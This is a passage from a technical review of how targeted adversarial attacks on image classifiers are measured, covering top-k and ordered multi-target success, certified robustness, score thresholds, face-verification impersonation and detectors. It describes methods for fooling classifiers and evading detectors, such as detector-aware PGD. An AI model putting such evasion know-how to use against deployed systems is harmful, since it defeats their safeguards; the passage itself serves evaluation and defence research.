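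The mean rank is much less informative about success at any particular list length. With a mean rank of 7.76 and 59.8% top-1 success, top-5 success could be anywhere from 59.8%, if t ranked sixth or lower in every failure, to 99.4%, if t ranked near the bottom in a handful of failures and second in the rest. At k = 20 the range is still about 67% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues plot top-k success against k for several victim models, and those curves are more useful than the means to someone who runs a service with a fixed list length. They show higher success with the new loss, especially at k = 1.

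### When mean rank and top-1 success disagree

In another test, Zhang and colleagues computed images on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together. With MobileNetV2 as the victim, the results were:

| Loss | Mean target rank | Top-1 success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.16 | 23.5% |
| Po-Trip | 53.26 | 24.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' loss | 10.21 | 50.1% |

Cross-entropy has the better mean rank, but Po-Trip puts t first slightly more often. The difference in top-1 success is seven images out of 1,000, so chance could easily explain it. The difference in mean rank, though it looks large, may also come from a small number of images, since moving t from first place to last on eleven images would raise the mean by more than ten. On Inception v3, the two losses tie at 14.9% top-1 success, while their mean ranks are 119 and 136.

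A few such images would not affect the median rank. But the median is 1 whenever an attack succeeds on more than half of the images, so it can't distinguish between strong attacks. Limiting how much each image can contribute is a compromise. Mopuri and colleagues did something similar for untargeted attacks. They measured success at seven values of K from 1 to 100 and reported the area under the curve. As with the formula for the mean, the area up to some K corresponds to a mean in which every rank beyond K counts as K + 1. The areas ranged from 0.02 for DeepFool, on all four networks, to 0.83 for PGD on GoogLeNet. A targeted version could set the largest K to the length of the longest list that the service shows.

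Any of these summaries still has to be read alongside the ranks of t on the clean images. Zhang and colleagues' tables give the rank of t only after the attack, so they don't show how far the attack moved it. Without the three aids to transfer, images made with the cross-entropy loss had a mean target rank of 607 on Inception v3, while a wrong class picked at random from 1,000 would average about 500. Only the clean ranks could show whether the targets in this collection started unusually low or the attack pushed them down on this network.

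For untargeted attacks, the same paper does report the rank that the new label had on the clean image. On ResNet-50, both the Carlini–Wagner loss and cross-entropy changed the label of every image, but the new label's average clean rank was 21 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 160 with cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner loss therefore mostly promoted classes that were already near the top. For targeted attacks, evaluators could report the clean rank of t or subtract the clean top-k rate from S_k.

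### When the rank is worth reporting

Zhang and colleagues themselves write that targeted top-k success is "not very meaningful" to anyone who cares only whether the final label is t. They value the rank as information about failures. If a photo library files each picture under one label, a target class ranked second helps the attacker no more than one ranked 900th. The rank would still help a researcher choose which attack to improve, but it wouldn't measure the risk to the library.

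The rank is more useful when attacks have nearly the same top-1 rate. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests on VGG-16, attacks using three different losses removed the true class from first place for 97.4%, 98.4% and 98.5% of images. But the mean rank of the true class was 77 with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 214 with cross-entropy and 431 with their own loss. The three attacks would probably have very different effects on a service that shows ten labels.

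They also argue that, by this measure, targeted transfer is nearly solved, because a mean target rank of 4.51 on DenseNet-121 is very close to the best possible value of 1. But distance from the ideal rank is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. Although 4.51 is close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the same attack failed to rank t first for 29.8% of the images. Their best untargeted attack on that network changed the label of more than 99% of images, even though it pushed the true class only to a mean rank of 483, far from the ideal of 1,000.

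### Several targets at once

So far the attacker has had one target and the system a list of k labels. Some attacks instead try to fill the first K places with K chosen classes. The phrase "top-5 attack" can therefore mean three different things:

| Attacker's goal | Condition for K = 5 | Chance in a random ordering of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| One target in the top five | t has rank 5 or better | 1 in 200 |
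| Unordered top-5 | the five chosen classes fill the top five in any order | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Ordered top-5 | the five chosen classes fill the top five in the chosen order | 1 in 990 trillion |

The odds show how much the demands differ, although a real network does not order classes at random. A larger k makes top-k success for one target easier, but filling K places gets harder as K grows. All three demands are the same at K = 1.

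Zhang and Wu introduced ordered attacks, partly because the true class stayed so close to first place in their tests. If the attacker chooses all the labels in the top K and leaves out the true class, it cannot remain there. For targets t₁ to t_K, the attacked image has to satisfy

z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(t_K) > z(j) for every class j that is not a target

With C classes, an ordered top-K attack must satisfy C − 1 inequalities. Of these, K − 1 keep the targets in order and C − K keep every other class below the last target. The ordered top-K success rate is the share of attacked images that satisfy all of them. An image with four of five targets in place counts as a failure, as does one with none.

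Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give two reasons to care about the order. It tests a network more severely, and an ordered list can look more plausible. They imagine a tool that ranks seven levels of cancer risk for a patient, and an attacker who changes a "very high" reading to "moderate, low, minimal". They say an unordered attack might produce "low, very high, minimal", which would look suspicious. But an unordered attack on those three classes succeeds only if all three are at the top, so a top-three list that includes "very high" is a failed attack. A successful unordered attack could still give an odd sequence such as "minimal, moderate, low", so the argument still holds, but with a weaker example.

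### How many places an attacker can dictate

*QuadAttacK* raised the practical limit from about 10 ordered targets to 20. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) then presented a stronger attack, RisingAttacK, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. RisingAttacK approximates the network's logits by linear functions of the pixels, which turns the ordering conditions into linear inequalities. It then finds the smallest change to the image that satisfies them, and repeats the process from the new image because the approximation holds only nearby. Both methods are white-box attacks with no fixed perturbation budget.

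They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that four networks all classified correctly, with five random lists of targets for each K. These are the ordered success rates on ResNet-50:

| K | RisingAttacK, 60 iterations | RisingAttacK, 30 iterations | QuadAttacK, 60 iterations | QuadAttacK, 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 95.9% |
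| 10 | 99.4% | 80.6% | 98.7% | 84.6% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 58.6% | 94.4% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 6.7% | 83.4% | 9.8% |
| 25 | 84.2% | 3.9% | 60.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 66.4% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0% |

With 60 iterations, RisingAttacK made the classifier's top 30 labels match the chosen labels in the chosen order in two-thirds of its attempts, but with 30 iterations it almost never did. The number of iterations hardly affected the result at K = 1, so an evaluator who checked only at K = 1 that the attack had run long enough would badly underestimate what it can do at K = 30. Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can also differ in computing time. At K = 30 with 60 iterations, RisingAttacK took 17 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took 3.4 seconds.

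The successful attacks at K = 30 also needed larger changes. Their average L∞ size was 0.051 (about 13/255), above the 8/255 that Paniagua and colleagues treat as the point where people start to notice a change. At K = 20 the average was 0.028, just below that threshold.

RisingAttacK did worse at K = 5 than at K = 10, which can't be a property of the network. An image whose first ten labels are correct also has its first five correct, and the first five entries of a random list of ten are a random list of five. A perfect attack would therefore succeed at least as often with five targets as with ten, apart from chance. The dip is much larger on ViT-B, a transformer, where RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1% of attempts at K = 5 and 99.4% at K = 10. Doubling the iterations at K = 5 slightly lowered its success, from 59.8% to 57.1%. The low success rate at K = 5 is due to a weakness of the attack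 and isn't evidence that ViT-B resists lists of five.

### A figure of merit that rewards failure

An attack without a fixed budget has two results, how often it succeeds and how much it changes the image. Paniagua and colleagues combine them in a figure of merit that compares method 1 with method 2:

FoM = (ASR₁ / ASR₂) × average of (ℓₚ of method 2 / ℓₚ of method 1)

ASR is the success rate, and the average is taken over the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the perturbations. A value above 1 means method 1 is better overall. By this measure, RisingAttacK beats QuadAttacK in almost every test, often by a factor of two or more.

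One of those wins is the test on ViT-B with five targets and 60 iterations. RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 99.8%. The figure of merit is nevertheless 1.76 in favour of RisingAttacK, because its average changes were between two and four times smaller. (The columns for L1 and L2 seem to have exchanged headings in the results, since L1 can never be the smaller of the two, but this does not affect the combined figure.)

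The problem is that each method's average covers only the images on which it succeeded. Suppose half of the images need a change of size 1 and the other half a change of size 5, in whatever norm is used. Method A finds the smallest change for every image, so it has 100% success and an average size of 3. Method B finds the same changes for the easy half but fails on the hard half, so it has 50% success and an average size of 1. The figure of merit for B against A is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. This ranks B above A, even though A does equally well on the easy half and also succeeds on the hard half.

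Paniagua and colleagues warn that the sizes are comparable only when the success rates are similar, but the figure of merit uses the sizes even when the rates are far apart. We don't know how much of RisingAttacK's advantage on ViT-B comes from easier images. Comparing the methods only on images where both succeeded would show this.

The ratio of success rates is also unreliable when one rate is close to zero. On ViT-B at K = 20 with 30 iterations, the figure of merit is about 1,611 because QuadAttacK succeeded on only two of 5,000 attempts. On ResNet-50 at K = 30, it is infinite because RisingAttacK succeeded on 11 of 5,000 and QuadAttacK on none. A plot of success against the permitted size of the change would avoid all of these problems, because it would include every attempt at every size and count failed attempts as failures.

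### Guarantees for the top k

A measured success rate is only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, whereas a certificate proves that no change up to a given size can alter some property of the output. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived a certificate for top-k predictions in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*.

Their method makes noisy copies of an image, 100,000 by default, by adding random Gaussian noise, and uses an ordinary network to predict the top class of each copy. The smoothed classifier's list consists of the k classes predicted most often. For a chosen class, the method then calculates a radius R such that the class stays on the list for every change to the image with an L2 length below R.

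For k = 1 the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on how often the class wins, q is an upper bound for its strongest rival, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For larger k, R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over s = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_s) + R/σ) / s

The left side is the lowest share of wins the class could have after a change of length R. The class drops off the list only if k rivals overtake it, including the weakest of them. The right side is an upper limit on the share that weakest rival could reach. Here q_s is the combined share of the s weakest among the k strongest rivals, and dividing by s gives their average, which the weakest cannot exceed.

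Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier predicts the true class 50% of the time and its two strongest rivals 30% and 10% of the time. The radius is about 0.13 for k = 1 and 0.32 for k = 2. It is larger for k = 2 because pushing the true class out of the top two also requires the attacker to raise the rival that starts at 10%.

On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues could guarantee that the true class stayed first for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8%, and in the top five for 62.8%, against any change with an L2 length below 0.5. Each guarantee has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, because the method relies on random samples. They prove that the guaranteed radius is the largest possible without further assumptions about the network.

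An L2 length of 0.5 is about the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed in Zhang and Wu's tests to make an undefended ResNet-50 assign an image to a random target class. The transfer experiments allow much larger changes. Their L∞ limit of 16/255 permits an L2 length of up to about 24 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, so these guarantees don't cover such attacks.

### Why the true class on the list does not keep t off it

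If the true class is certain to stay first, t cannot come first, so the 46.6% means that no attack of that size can achieve a top-1 targeted success rate above about 53.4% on those images. The 62.8% sets no such limit because it only guarantees the true class a place in the top five. Every image could keep its true class there while t ranked first. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced this outcome for 87.0% of the images in Zhang and Wu's tests.

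A certificate has to cover the whole top-k list to guarantee that t stays out. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, call a network top-k robust at an image if no change within the given radius alters the set of its k highest classes, although their order may vary. If t is not in that set for the clean image, an attacker limited to that radius cannot bring it in. Leino and Fredrikson point out that Jia and colleagues' method could give the same guarantee if one took the smallest radius among all k classes on the list. Within that radius, all k classes are certain to stay, so no other class can enter.

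This condition is sometimes stricter than ordinary robustness. Suppose the logits of three classes are 10, 5 and 4.9, and a small change to the image can shift any of them by up to 1. The first class stays first, but the second and third can swap places, so the network is top-1 robust but not top-2 robust at this image. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the set of top k classes to stay fixed for at least one k up to K. Read literally, their formula allows a different k for each altered image, but their explanation and certificates use a single k for all altered images.

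They trained networks to satisfy the relaxed condition within an L2 radius of 0.141, and had the networks reject any image for which the condition could not be certified. The accuracy below is the share of images that have a certified set containing the true class.

| Image collection | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | top-1 | 74.9% | 20.4% |
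| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | top-1 | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | top-1 | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from the easier condition. Many satellite images labelled "highway" show a road through fields or beside a river, and the relaxed network could certify "highway" together with "annual crop" when it could not certify either alone. An attacker may still choose which of the two labels ranks first. Leino and Fredrikson consider this harmless if both labels are reasonable, but moving "annual crop" into first place is a full top-1 success for an attacker who targets that class.

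The guarantee also applies only at the k that the network certified. If the network certified a set of two classes but the system shows five, t can still appear in third place. So despite its name, a relaxed top-5 guarantee does not necessarily keep t off a list of five.

Leino and Fredrikson's other condition, affinity robustness, lets the designer decide which classes may share a certified set. On EuroSAT, they allowed any class to share one with "highway" and "river", which raised certified accuracy from 74.9% to 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, they allowed only classes from the same broader group, such as two kinds of tree, to share a set, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 32.3%. A designer who worries about false reports of t can leave t out of every shared set. The network then certifies t only by itself, and an attacker cannot add t to a certified set that did not contain it.

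The calculation behind these certificates also suggests a direct test for one target. The networks come with a bound L on how fast the difference between the logits of any class j and t can change as the image changes. Within a radius ε, class j is certain to stay ahead of t if

z_j − zₜ > ε · L

If this holds for at least k classes, t cannot enter the top k. The test does not use the true class, and it remains valid if those k classes change order among themselves. The share of source images that do not meet this condition is an upper limit on top-k success for t under any attack within the radius.

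## Crossing a score threshold

An alarm that sounds when the score for "knife" reaches 0.9 takes no account of where "knife" ranks among the classes. To set it off, an attacker has to raise one score to a fixed level. The threshold-crossing rate is the share of attacked source images for which the score of t reaches the threshold τ:

H(τ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[sₜ(x′ᵢ) ≥ τ]

where sₜ(x′ᵢ) is the score of t for attacked image i. If all source images lie outside t, H(τ) is also the false-positive rate of t when attackers alter every image.

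### The crossing rate as a curve

Every score is at least 0, so H(0) is 100%, and the rate can only fall as τ rises. Its curve is steepest at the scores that many attacked images share. The same curve for clean images outside t normally falls at much lower values of τ. False-positive inflation is either the difference between the two curves or their ratio, measured at the τ that a system uses.

With softmax scores, a class that scores above 0.5 must rank first, so the crossing rate can't exceed the top-1 success rate at any threshold τ above 0.5. The top class of m scores at least 1/m, so the crossing rate can't be below the top-1 success rate at τ = 1/m. Neither limit holds for sigmoid scores.

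The mean confidence of successful attacks (the average score of t over the images where it ranks first) cannot replace the curve because it leaves out the failures. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 100 images, and t ranks first only where it scores above 0.5. Attack A gives t a score of 0.99 on 20 images and 0.05 on the rest. Attack B gives it 0.95 on 60 images, 0.60 on 30 and 0.10 on 10. Attack A has the higher mean confidence, 0.99 against about 0.83, although it succeeds on only 20 images and Attack B succeeds on 90.

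| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence of successes | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Crossing rate at τ = 0.5 | 20% | 90% |
| Crossing rate at τ = 0.9 | 20% | 60% |
| Crossing rate at τ = 0.97 | 20% | 0% |

Attack A has the higher mean confidence, but attack B sets off three times as many alarms at τ = 0.9. The mean score of t over all images, including failures, is 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B. This mean equals the area under the curve, but it can't show that A is the more dangerous attack at τ = 0.97.

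### Setting the threshold from clean images

An operator can choose τ by fixing the false-positive rate on clean images. Suppose the operator runs the classifier on 100,000 clean images that contain no knife and sets τ so that exactly 100 of them reach it, which makes the clean rate 0.1%. If an attack raises the "knife" score to at least τ on 300 of 1,000 source images, the crossing rate is 30%, or 300 times the clean rate. This ratio assumes that attackers alter every image. If they alter 1% of the images, the mixture formula gives a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, or four times the clean rate.

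Comparing networks at the same clean rate keeps the ratio from making a network look worse for having fewer clean errors. If every network has a clean rate of 0.1%, the crossing rate, the difference and the ratio all rank them in the same order. None of these metrics shows how many real knives each network still detects. At this operating point, one network might detect 95% of the knives and another only 40%, so the true-positive rate should be reported with the result.

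The operator can instead fix the true-positive rate, for example by choosing the τ that 95% of real knife pictures reach. The clean false-positive rate at that τ then depends on the network. Two networks with the same 30% crossing rate could have clean rates of 0.1% and 1%, so their ratios of crossing rate to clean rate would be 300 and 30.

A threshold set from a small sample is unreliable. With only 1,000 clean images, setting τ for a 0.1% clean rate means using the highest score in the sample. The true clean rate at that τ could be anywhere from about 0.0025% to 0.37% (a 95% range), so a 30% crossing rate could mean inflation by a factor of about 80 to 12,000.

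### What calibration changes

A threshold of 0.9 on a network's raw score requires 90% certainty only if the network is calibrated. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a calibrated network as one that is right on a share c of the images for which its top score is c.

A common adjustment divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This changes the scores but not the order of the classes within one image. As Pang and colleagues point out, however, it can change which of two images has the higher score for t. Suppose a network has five classes. On one image, t has a logit of 2, one rival has 1, and the others are low enough to ignore. On another image, t has 2 and all four rivals have 0. The scores of t are about 0.73 and 0.65. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.88 and 0.93, so the second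 image passes some thresholds that the first does not. Changing the temperature can therefore affect which attacked images cross τ, even if the operator resets τ to keep the same clean rate. This can't happen with sigmoid scores, because dividing by the temperature keeps all images in the same order.

Calibration doesn't determine the false-positive rate on clean images, because it doesn't determine how often a network gives high scores. Suppose two calibrated networks never score "knife" above 0.9, but one gives that score to 1% of clean images and the other to 0.1%. For both networks, a tenth of the images scored 0.9 show no knife, so at τ = 0.9 the false-positive rates are roughly 0.1% and 0.01%. Calibration also doesn't carry over to attacked images, because it describes an average over ordinary data. When an attacker raises the score of a non-knife image to 0.9, the chance that it shows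 a knife is still zero.

The same score threshold can protect one network much better than another. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) searched for small changes to each of 300 CIFAR-10 images that would give any wrong label a score of at least 0.9. The L∞ budget was 0.03 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 8/255. They succeeded on 277 images with an ordinary network and on 26 with an adversarially trained one.

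Only a small part of this gap arises because 0.9 is a stricter threshold for the adversarially trained network, which reached it on 87% to 90% of the clean images it classified correctly, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. The gap remained large when Wu and colleagues used a smaller budget of 0.01 and raised τ for the ordinary network to 0.99, which 93% of its correctly classified clean images still reached. The attack pushed a wrong label past 0.99 on 98.9% of images for the ordinary network, but past 0.9 on only 2.2% for the adversarially trained one.

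### Several labels per image

When each label has its own sigmoid, t can cross τ without any other label dropping below it. Van Thiel's *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* gives an example from a network that recognises 80 kinds of object and reports every label with a score of at least 0.5. For a photograph of a person and a fire hydrant, it reported both, along with a car and an umbrella that weren't there. After one attack, "fire hydrant" and "umbrella" had dropped out and ten new labels had appeared, but "person" still scored 98%, so a user who checked only that label would not have noticed the change.

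Sigmoid scores are independent only in that they don't have to add up to one. They still come from the same network, and van Thiel found that when labels often appear together in the training images, their scores tend to rise together under attack. An attack meant to add "fork" might therefore add "dining table" too. To avoid such side effects, *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) removes from each step the part of the change that would affect labels outside the target set. An evaluator can report both how often t's score crosses τ and how often it does so while every other label stays the same.

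Labels also differ in how easily an attack can add them. Van Thiel attacked each label separately on 100 images, using two networks on two image collections. In three of the four combinations, absent labels that the network scored higher before the attack were easier to add, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76. In the fourth, the network gave all absent labels very low scores. Labels that were common in the training data also tended to score higher when absent. With one threshold for all labels, the common ones therefore start closer to it. Separate thresholds, set to give each label the same clean false-positive rate, would probably narrow this difference.

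An attack can raise many scores substantially but push few of them past the threshold. In one of van Thiel's examples, a standard attack on all 80 labels left 14 scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold, because it spread a small perturbation budget over too many targets. Van Thiel achieved up to 131% more label changes at the same budget by choosing a subset of labels to attack, and up to 61% more by prioritizing labels near the threshold. Other research has also expanded attacks on many labels at once. *JMA* (2024) reports targeted changes to as many as half of the labels in complex tasks, and *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) builds a universal perturbation for each label that attackers can add together.

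Some multi-label systems return a fixed number of labels instead of using a fixed threshold. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes such a top-k list as a threshold that varies from image to image. To get onto the list, the target label t must score higher than the k-th highest of the other labels. That k-th score might be 0.05 for a picture of a single object and 0.9 for a crowded street, so the same score for t can succeed on one picture and fail on the other. The paper defines its targeted attack as the unordered top-k attack with the extra condition that none of the k chosen labels is true. An attacker who only needs to add t to a thresholded output doesn't have to displace any other label.

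### Face verification

A face-verification system compares a new photograph with a stored one of the person the user claims to be, and accepts the claim if the similarity between the two photographs reaches τ. In a targeted attack, the attacker impersonates a victim, who is the target t. The operator usually sets τ to give a chosen false acceptance rate (FAR) on pairs of photographs of different people. The crossing rate at that τ is the spoof FAR from the biometric formula.

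An impersonation rate means little without the FAR at which it was measured. Suppose the similarity of two different people follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and an attack raises the mean to 0.3 without changing the spread. These invented figures give:

| FAR | Threshold τ | Impersonation rate | Ratio to FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.233 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 | 46% | 460 |
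| 0.01% | 0.372 | 24% | 2,400 |

A stricter threshold cuts successful impersonations by two-thirds, but it cuts ordinary false acceptances even more, so the ratio of impersonations to false acceptances rises more than thirtyfold. The system set to a 0.01% false-acceptance rate is safer, even though its ratio looks the worst.

Evaluators who compute the attack against the same stored photograph that the system uses will probably overestimate the success of an attacker who has only a different picture of the victim. If the system searches a list of people instead of checking one claimed identity, the baseline also depends on what counts as a success. With a FAR of 0.1% per comparison and 1,000 people on the list, an ordinary stranger would match at least one of them about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Researchers who count a match with anyone on the list should compare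 their result with this 63%, while those who require a match with one chosen victim should compare it with 0.1%.

### Classifiers that can decline to answer

Some classifiers report the top class only if its score reaches a threshold τ and otherwise give no answer. If the scores are softmax outputs and τ is above 0.5, such a classifier reports the target class t exactly when the score of t reaches τ, so the crossing rate equals the rate at which it reports t.

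Wu and colleagues tested this option on their adversarially trained network. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, they targeted every wrong label and kept the result with the highest score. The table gives the share of images for which a wrong label was accepted.

| L∞ budget | No threshold | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
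| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

At the smallest budget, a threshold of 0.9 stopped four-fifths of the wrong answers, but at the largest it stopped only about a seventh. Raising the threshold to 0.99 helped more but also rejected about a quarter of the correctly classified clean images. These results count any wrong label as a success, so the success rate for one chosen target t can only be the same or lower.

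The 29.7% is also more than three times the 8.7% (26 in 300) that Wu and colleagues found earlier for the same network, budget and threshold. Both the images and the attack differed, but the lower figure probably reflects a less thorough search by the earlier attack.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks specifically for use with a threshold. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the true class a high score on attacked images. Their method, CCAT, teaches it to become less certain as the change to the image grows. For a change of size ‖δ‖∞ within the budget ε, the network learns to output a mixture that gives the true label a weight of

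λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all classes. At half the budget, λ is already only about 0.001. The hope is that the network will also be uncertain about larger or different changes that it never saw in training, so that the threshold rejects them.

Stutz and colleagues set τ on separate clean images so that 99% of the correctly classified ones passed. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, this gave a τ of about 0.6 for CCAT. They then measured the error after rejection, which is the number of images for which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer that passes τ, divided by the number for which some such change produces any answer that passes. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so the denominator includes nearly every image, and dividing by all test images would give a similar result.

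The next table shows this error for each image's worst result across up to seven kinds of attack. Both methods had a reject option and trained only on L∞ changes of up to 0.03.

| Attack budget | SVHN: adversarial training | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞ 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
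| L1 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training against kinds of change not used in training. Against the L∞ attacks used in training, it was better on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images, without rejection, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training.

Pang and colleagues tested CCAT again on CIFAR-10 a year later, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified examples. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy on accepted images was 51.7% under a 100-step PGD attack but 34.2% under an attack that tries several target classes. The accuracy of TRADES, another form of adversarial training, fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%. The weaker PGD attack therefore understated the gap between the two defences, which was 5.9 percentage points under PGD and 19.5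 under the stronger attack.

The later test's accuracy of 34.2% is an error of 65.8%, close to the 68.4% that Stutz and colleagues originally reported, although the networks and thresholds differed. The test therefore supports their figure for this budget and shows how misleading a PGD result alone would have been. It gives less support to CCAT's advantage against other kinds of perturbation. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, a quarter of the budget in the table above, accuracy under PGD was 67.1% for CCAT and 69.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

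### Attacks that also have to evade a detector

A system can also use a separate detector to reject images that look manipulated. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, argue that the share of attacked images a detector catches is not enough to judge it, because an attack that fails to fool the classifier doesn't need catching. They instead measure the undetected targeted rate:

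Rₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ and d(x′ᵢ) ≤ θ]

The detector's score is d and its threshold is θ. An attacked image counts as a success only if the classifier outputs the target class t and the detector does not reject the image.

Qin and colleagues' detector redraws the image from the network's internal description of the reported class. If the network reports an 8 for a picture of a 3, the redrawn picture should look more like an 8, so the distance d between the two pictures should be large. They set θ so that the detector flagged 5% of clean images, and they chose targets at random. They tested a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers, and two convolutional networks, one of which redrew the image without using the reported class.

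| Network and images | PGD: success / undetected | Detector-aware PGD: success / undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule, handwritten digits | 86% / 0% | 50.7% / 33.7% |
| Convolutional with class, handwritten digits | 95% / 0% | 98.6% / 68.1% |
| Convolutional without class, handwritten digits | 100% / 0% | 95.5% / 71.2% |

PGD reached the target on 86% of digits with the capsule network, but the detector caught essentially every success. When Qin and colleagues changed the attack to also reduce d, the success rate fell to 50.7% but the undetected rate rose to 33.7%. Judged by targeted success rate alone, this detector-aware attack would seem weaker, though it is more dangerous. On SVHN, its undetected rate was 79.2% on the capsule network and 97.9% and 99.3% on the other two networks.

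The capsule network's figures should be interpreted with some caution because many of the altered images had begun to look like the target class to people as well. Classifying an altered 3 as an 8 is not really a false positive if the image now looks like an 8.

Calculating inflation from the undetected rate requires a baseline, which is the share of clean images outside t that the network classifies as t and the detector does not flag. Qin and colleagues found that the capsule system misclassified and failed to flag about 0.2% of clean digits, an average of about 0.02% for each of the nine wrong digits. The detector-aware attack raised the rate to roughly 1,500 times this baseline, with a range of about 1,200 to 2,000 because the 0.2% is rounded.

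None of these papers uses "false-positive rate" for the rate of class t. Qin and colleagues use it in the usual sense for detectors, while Stutz and colleagues treat correctly classified clean images as the positives:

| Use | What "false-positive rate" means |
|---|---|
| Rate for class t | share of images outside t that the system reports as t |
| Stutz and colleagues | share of attacked images that pass the threshold |
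| Qin and colleagues | share of clean images that the detector flags as attacked |

A stricter filter lets fewer attacked images through, which lowers the rate that Stutz and colleagues report. It also flags more clean images, which raises the rate in Qin and colleagues' paper.

### Attacks that stop too early

Many attacks stop as soon as t ranks first, or look for the smallest change that puts it there. This is enough to measure top-1 success but not the risk to a system with a high threshold. When t ties with another class for the highest softmax score, that score is at most 0.5. An attack that stops just beyond this point will almost never reach τ = 0.9, so the measured crossing rate will be near zero even if the remaining budget would have allowed the attack to cross the threshold.

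Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, a margin κ by which the logit of t must exceed all the others. With C classes, a margin of κ guarantees a softmax score of at least 1 / (1 + (C − 1)·exp(−κ)), so t is certain to reach τ if

κ ≥ log((C − 1) · τ / (1 − τ))

With softmax scores and τ = 0.9, the target class t is guaranteed to reach the threshold if its logit exceeds every other logit by about 4.4 with ten classes, or 9.1 with 1,000. A margin of about 2.2 is enough if only one other class has a non-negligible score. With sigmoid scores, no margin over the other classes guarantees that t crosses τ. For example, if an attack changes the logits of cat, dog and fox to −1, −2 and −0.5, fox ranks first but has a sigmoid score of only 0.38.

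Pang and colleagues' results show how much stopping an attack early can matter. They added a second output to an adversarially trained network and rejected images when that output was low. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. But AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, and it returns the clean image whenever it fails. The accuracy after rejection therefore combines untouched images with altered ones that were not optimised to pass a threshold. The network misclassified about 51% of all images, including some it got wrong without an attack. If the threshold kept nearly all correct answers, only about 9% of all images were both wrong and accepted. Under GAMA-FW, a different attack, no version of the defence had an accuracy above 54.1%.

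Passing a strict threshold usually takes a larger change to the image than fooling the classifier alone. Pang and colleagues searched for the smallest change that fooled the classifier, and then for the smallest that also put the rejection score above its median on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the second change was 2.1 to 3.8 times as large as the first, depending on the defence and the norm. An attack that easily changes the label at a given budget may therefore be unable to cross a high threshold, but the evaluator has to test this with an attack designed to cross it.

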